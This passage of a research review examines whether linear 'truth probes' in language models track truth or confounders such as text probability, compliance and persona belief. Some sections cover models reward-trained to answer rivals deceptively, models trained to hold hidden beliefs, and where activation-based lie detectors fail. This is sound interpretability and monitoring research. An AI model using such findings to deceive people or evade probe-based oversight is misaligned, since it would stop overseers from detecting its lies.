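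For each pair of domains, Ying and colleagues measured the similarity between the transferred probe and the target domain's own probe. The weighted similarity predicted the transferred probe's AUC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested eight combinations of model, layer and type of data. The R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted version in every combination, while it ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary version.

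They also explain why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If there are equally many true and false statements, the scores are bell-shaped and the target domain's own probe separates them almost perfectly, then

AUC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Both formulas depend only on s:

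| s | AUC | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Over this range, the AUC is close to 0.5 plus 0.58 times the weighted similarity. The fit is worse (R² of 0.79) if the target domain's own probe uses the difference of means.

The same formulas show why an R² of 0.98 explains less than it seems to. If the target domain's own probe is almost perfect, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so correlating another probe's scores with them is just another way to measure how well that probe classifies the data. Al Zami and colleagues confirmed this on their sets of lies. The weighted similarity predicted transfer with an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary version, but the plain correlation between scores and labels reached 0.93. Computing the weighted similarity also requires labelled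 data from the target domain, and a researcher who has that data could measure the AUC directly.

The weighted version still shows that the low cosine similarities reported by Azizian and colleagues do not by themselves mean that their probes use different information. The probes' failures to transfer are stronger evidence of a difference, because Azizian and colleagues measured them with AUC, which does not depend on the choice of similarity measure.

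### Sentences about the probe itself

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on different grounds that no probe could cover all truths, whatever the model represents. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of its own truth. It uses the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels this sentence true, the sentence is false, and if the probe labels it false, the sentence is true, so either label is wrong.

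Using scores between 0 and 1 only partly avoids the contradiction. The sentence "This sentence is not true" could consistently get a score of 0.5, the solution to x = 1 − x. But "This sentence's score is below 0.5" still leads to a contradiction. Jansma also tested paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, which had labelled 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly. The probe's scores on the paradoxical sentences followed no clear pattern.

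The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe. It still allows one that is right about every statement on cities, chromosomes or Peter Pan, since none of these statements mention the probe's output. The argument applies equally to linear and non-linear classifiers, so despite the paper's title, it doesn't bear on whether truth about ordinary facts lies along a direction.

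## Checking whether the direction tracks truth or something that goes with it

A direction can work on negations, new topics and new datasets and still follow some other property that usually goes with truth. Wording cues are one such property, and a text classifier can measure them. Four others are harder to rule out because they match the truth labels on almost all ordinary factual statements:

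| Rival property | Why it usually matches truth | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| How probable the text is | True statements about well-known facts tend to be more probable | After a series of false answers that earned points |
| The answer the model is about to give | Models get most easy questions right | Questions that the model answers incorrectly |
| The answer the prompt calls for | Most prompts call for a correct answer | Instructions to answer falsely |
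| What a persona believes | The default assistant's beliefs are mostly correct | A medieval physician or a flat-earther |

Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset tests whether a direction tracks text probability, but its text makes no factual claims. A more direct test for any other property the direction might track uses statements for which that property and truth would give different labels.

### Building data in which truth and a rival disagree

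Suppose a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and tells the model to put its answer in square brackets. Suppose also that the probe's score rises by 2 if the answer is true and falls by 2 if it is false. The score also rises by 3 if the answer is in brackets and falls by 3 if it isn't.

| Answer | True? | Follows the instruction? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 in square brackets | yes | yes | 5 |
| 13 in round brackets | yes | no | −1 |
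| 11 in square brackets | no | yes | 1 |
| 11 in round brackets | no | no | −5 |

If the data contain only 13 in square brackets and 11 in round ones, the AUC is 1 and doesn't reveal the influence of the format. If they contain only 13 in round brackets and 11 in square ones, truth and format always conflict and the AUC is 0, even though the true answer still scores 4 points higher than the false one in the same brackets. An AUC of 0 on conflicting cases therefore shows that the rival influences the score more than truth does, but truth may still have some influence. Swapping the 2 and the 3 would give an AUC of 1 on these cases, although the rival would still affect the score. The researcher can measure both influences if the data contain all four combinations of answer and brackets.

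Another option is to hold truth fixed and vary only the property that might be mistaken for it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use historical personas such as Charles Darwin and compare statements the persona should endorse with statements on the same topics that the persona should reject. Both kinds are false today, so truth cannot explain a higher score for the endorsed ones. Text probability still could, because a falsehood that people once believed probably appears in more texts than one that nobody believed. Scoring the same statements without the persona would show how much of the difference does not depend on it.

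### Identical labels give identical probes

Conflicting cases matter in training as well as in testing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies a game in which the system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and their meanings change on every trial so that the letter alone doesn't reveal the value.

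On ally trials, the prescribed answer matches the true value. If a researcher uses only these trials to fit one probe to the true value and another to the prescribed answer, both probes have the same training activations and labels, so they end up with the same w and b.

A Gemma-2-9B model learned through rewards to answer every rival falsely. On rival trials, a probe fitted only on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 for truth, while a mixed probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000. Three training runs of the model gave the same pattern. In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, so the mixed probe is not the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, which would give a similarity of −1.

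A probe fitted where the two labels coincide does not always follow the prescribed answer. A Llama and a Mistral model trained on the same game learned to give all rivals the same answer, whatever the flag's value, so they were wrong about half the time. Probes fitted only on their ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. In a Llama-3.1-8B that was not trained on the game but followed a prompt to deceive rivals, two probes disagreed on the same trials. The probe refitted to that prompt's ally trials had an AUC of 0.080, while the one fitted under a different prompt and kept fixed had an AUC of 0.986. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so ally trials alone gave no reason to prefer either.

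The improvement to 1.000 may come partly from extra training data, because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350, and no comparison used equal numbers. The prompt also states the flag's value, which the probe could read from a copy of the input that the model keeps.

A harder version of the game addresses the second problem. The model has to compute the flag from a rule, such as that the flag is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, as we would expect if it detects something the model has computed. But in a reward-trained Gemma model, the AUC fell as low as 0.282 when directions fitted on stated flags were applied unchanged to computed ones. A direction can therefore be perfect on both allies and rivals and still fail when the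 model has to compute the fact instead of being given it.

Mixed training also needs labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which someone monitoring a model may not have if nobody has yet caught it lying.

### Role-play and three confounder tests

Von Klinski and colleagues use full-sentence replies to test whether a direction tracks truth or something that goes with it. They prompted three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Each character answered about 100 yes/no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts, and the models answered the same questions in their default assistant role. After filtering by a language model and by hand, 1,486 questions remained, each with one true and one false reply from every model.

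We cannot tell from the data in this form what a probe tracks. Every false reply follows a character's prompt and every true reply follows the default prompt, so a probe could get an AUC of 1 by detecting which prompt was used. The true reply also tends to be the more probable one (in 83% of pairs for Llama). Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also put both replies after the character's prompt. The true reply then breaks the instruction to play the character, contradicts the character's beliefs and is usually the less probable of the two.

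Three further tests examine these rival explanations separately. For text probability, the model sees 16 rounds of simple questions in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. After these rounds, in which nearly all the answers are false, the false answer to the next question is always more probable than the true one. For persona belief, the prompt describes a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. For compliance, the prompt requires one kind of bracket, but an incorrect sum appears in the required kind and the correct sum in another.

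The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. "Own prompt" means each reply follows the prompt that produced it, and "shared prompt" means both replies follow the character's prompt.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Text probability | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and translation statements, with negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
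| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
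| von Klinski and colleagues' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's AUC falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when both replies follow the same prompt, which shows how much the prompt can contribute to the score. The probe's training data came from prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, so the prompt also predicted the label in training.

Training on balanced true and false statements did not prevent the failures on compliance. The probe trained on plain city and translation statements, which contain no instructions, has an AUC of 0.070. Only one earlier probe, built from a single question about whether the model is being deceptive, did well on compliance (0.956), and its AUC for persona belief was 0.000. But the compliance test contains only cases where truth and compliance conflict. The low scores therefore show that something associated with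 compliance outweighs truth, but not how much influence truth has. Adding the two combinations where truth and compliance agree would show that.

The last row is a logistic-regression probe trained on equal numbers of three kinds of example. The first two are affirmative facts and negated facts, both presented as chat replies. The third is questions about chemical symbols, each with an instruction to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", whichever is wrong for that question. On these questions, the model assigned the wrong answer more than 99% of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

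The perfect scores for text probability and compliance are unsurprising because the training data included conflicts of the same kind. The score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence that the direction tracks truth, because the probe was trained on cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, with no examples involving astrologers or conspiracy theorists. For a difference-of-means probe, the mixture would need more conflicting examples because, as with negations, the unwanted direction cancels out only when agreeing and conflicting examples are equally common.

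Passing the three tests does not rule out other explanations for a probe's results. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had almost perfect AUCs on all three but only 0.171 with a shared prompt, so something the tests don't cover must have affected its scores. Models can also state falsehoods for reasons other than playing a prompted character. Activation-based detectors did badly on models that Cooney, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained to hold hidden beliefs. A judge that reads the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

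### Comparing the probe with the model's own answer

von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so their data cannot separate truth from the answer the model would ordinarily give. Separating these takes questions that the model gets wrong, on which a truth probe should do better than the model's own answer. The result depends heavily on how researchers obtain that answer.

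In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a correct answer's activation and those of the wrong answers. They used this difference as a direction and chose the option that scored highest along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this method was 61.1% accurate for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B. Choosing the option whose text had the highest probability under the model gave 41.0% and 44.4%. They concluded that the models' internal representations contain more information about correctness than the models use in their output.

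The probability of an answer's text is a poor measure of what the model would answer, though, because it also depends on the answer's length and how common its words are. The usual way to ask a multiple-choice question is to list the options and have the model pick a letter. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* compares directions with these lettered answers on the same benchmarks and reaches the opposite conclusion. The direction did worse than the lettered answer in all 36 comparisons, except on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret, because a direction fitted on the benchmark's labelled answers can learn its wording cues, while a model that only answers the questions has no labels to learn them from.

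A sensible question can give a misleading result if the researcher reads the wrong token. P(True), a common method, shows the model an answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a widely used software library that reads the probability of "True" at a position where Qwen3 models write some other token. For Qwen3-4B, reading that position gave an AUC of 0.423 on MMLU exam questions and 0.185 on TriviaQA. Ending the prompt with "The possible answer is (", so that the next token is the letter of the verdict, raised the average AUC on MMLU by 0.129 across the three Qwen3 models.

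When P(True) works, the model's output can predict its errors better than a probe does. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84 for P(True) across eight settings, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the activations. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave only 0.50 to 0.59, so this comparison, too, depends on how researchers ask. The best predictor was the share of five other models that failed the same question, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. Much of an error probe's score may therefore come from recognising questions that are difficult for any model.

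The most convincing case of a probe beating the model's output comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which uses a task designed to exclude such shortcuts. The model is given a series of moves an ant makes on a grid and judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the correct ones from other questions, so a classifier given only the proposed position has an AUC of exactly 0.500. On short paths, the model's own verdict had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe had 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow, the verdict fell to 0.54 and the probe to 0.58. When models instead wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

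A higher score for the probe also doesn't mean that the model "knows" the truth and outputs something else. In an early study of two models from 2019 and 2021, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at how confident the probe and the model were when they disagreed. These are the accuracies for GPT-J, the newer of the two:

| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
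|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

When the probe and the model disagreed on BoolQ and SciQ, at least one of them was usually unsure, and the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. Averaging the two improved results on SciQ, which shows that they made different mistakes. Only CREAK had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and there GPT-J answered barely better than chance with the single prompt Liu, Casper and colleagues used. Unlike the model, the probe had also been trained on labelled examples. When they fine-tuned the older model, GPT2-XL, on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

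### How a truth direction could arise from mostly consistent text

Azaria and Mitchell argued that a network that predicts text well should compute something about truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a specific way this could produce a truth direction. Its premise is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

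The paper supports the premise with annotated news articles, in which two events from the same article are both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because in such annotation schemes the label usually means the article reports that the event did not happen, not that the article is wrong. The paper's main contribution is a small model that shows how the mechanism could work.

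The model's training sequences contain two facts, such as "Paris France Lima Peru". With probability ρ, both countries are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first one is correct has to give the same probabilities for the last word in every case. If the number of possible answers is very large, knowing whether the sequence is true reduces its average prediction error on that word by

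H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. The gain is 1 bit if half the sequences are true. If 99% are true it is only 0.08 bits, but training can still reward the model for telling the difference.

A simplified example shows how the difference becomes linear. Suppose the token "Paris" adds 1 to a coordinate for France and subtracts 1 from a coordinate for Paris, while the token "France" does the reverse. These contributions cancel in "Paris France" but not in "Paris Peru", because "Peru" subtracts 1 from its own coordinate and adds 1 to the one for Lima. This leaves four coordinates of size 1, which form a vector of length 2. Suppose the activation also has a constant coordinate equal to 1.

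At this stage, no linear probe can separate true from false pairs in general, because the true ones all lie at the same point and the false ones surround it in many directions. But language models contain normalisation steps, which rescale each activation to a standard length. If that length is 1, the constant coordinate stays at 1 for the true pair and becomes 1/√(1 + 4), or about 0.45, for the false one. A probe that uses only this coordinate can now separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their one-layer model has a linear separator with normalisation but not without it. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement.

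They then trained a model of this kind on sequences of which 99% were true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but its activations did not separate true from false until about batch 7,500. When all the sequences were true, a model that could also learn where to direct its attention did not develop this separation.

In the simulation, "true" means "the usual pairing in the training data", so a misconception that appears more often than its correction would count as true. Also, the useful quantity for prediction is whether the current text is the kind that gets facts right, which is close to what a persona would believe. If real truth directions arise this way, we should expect them to be mixed with rival properties like these from the start.

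Some evidence suggests that Llama-3-8B behaves the same way. After two false sentences, the correct ending of a new sentence was about 4.5 times less probable than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. This agrees with the hypothesis, but it does not show that the large model computes truth in the same way as the small one.

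### Adding a direction and removing it

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations or removing it, but both tests can mislead. Marks and Tegmark's truth direction had a large effect on LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false answers, but so did their direction for probable text. Intervention tests, like classification tests, therefore need cases where truth conflicts with properties that usually accompany it, such as probability.

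A direction that predicts truth better may have less effect on the output. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B model, *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared the two probes' directions on rival trials where the flag was 1. When different amounts of the ally-only direction were added at layer 32, the share of truthful answers ranged from 0.161 to 0.929. For the mixed direction, which ranks truth correctly for both allies and rivals, the range was only 0.365 to 0.524. While the mixed direction was changing these answers, the model gave no truthful answers on trials where the flag was 0. Each amount was the same on every trial, so the intervention may have pushed the model towards one answer instead of changing how it used the flag's value. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

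Removing the direction a probe reads may not remove the information, as *Refit the Probe* illustrates with two coordinates. Suppose the activation is (y, y) and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

Deleting the first copy makes the model's accuracy collapse if its later layers use that copy, even though the information is still available in the second. If they use the second copy, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model depends on y. Accuracy after the deletion therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the information. Refitting a probe after the deletion tests whether the information can still be read.

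In small models trained to track brackets and other sequences, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 runs. These were not truth probes, but large models also seem to represent truth along several directions. Ying and colleagues removed one truth direction after another and found that the first five were all accurate across the domains tested.

For a stronger test, the researcher keeps removing directions in this way until no linear probe beats chance, then deletes all of them while the model runs and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting all the directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the sequence tasks, while deleting random ones removed less than 3%. In one of these models, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy on one task by only 0.02%, which would have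 suggested that the model didn't use the information.

Even this stronger test can leave information that only a non-linear probe could read. If truth and text probability coincide in the statements used to find the directions, the procedure also removes both, and losing either one could cause a large drop.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) removed the truth directions in models playing a persona with false beliefs. When Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models took on the role of a European scholar in 1500, they said that 41% to 89% of the false statements believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true". But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%.

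Ghosh concludes that the persona changes the answers mainly through some other feature, but is less confident of this than of the effect itself. As in the two-coordinate example, the model may instead have used a copy of the truth information that the removal left in place. Refitting a probe after the removal would help distinguish these explanations. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but removing its direction reduced the effect by only 1% to 18%. A direction may therefore closely match the model's output but have little part in producing it.
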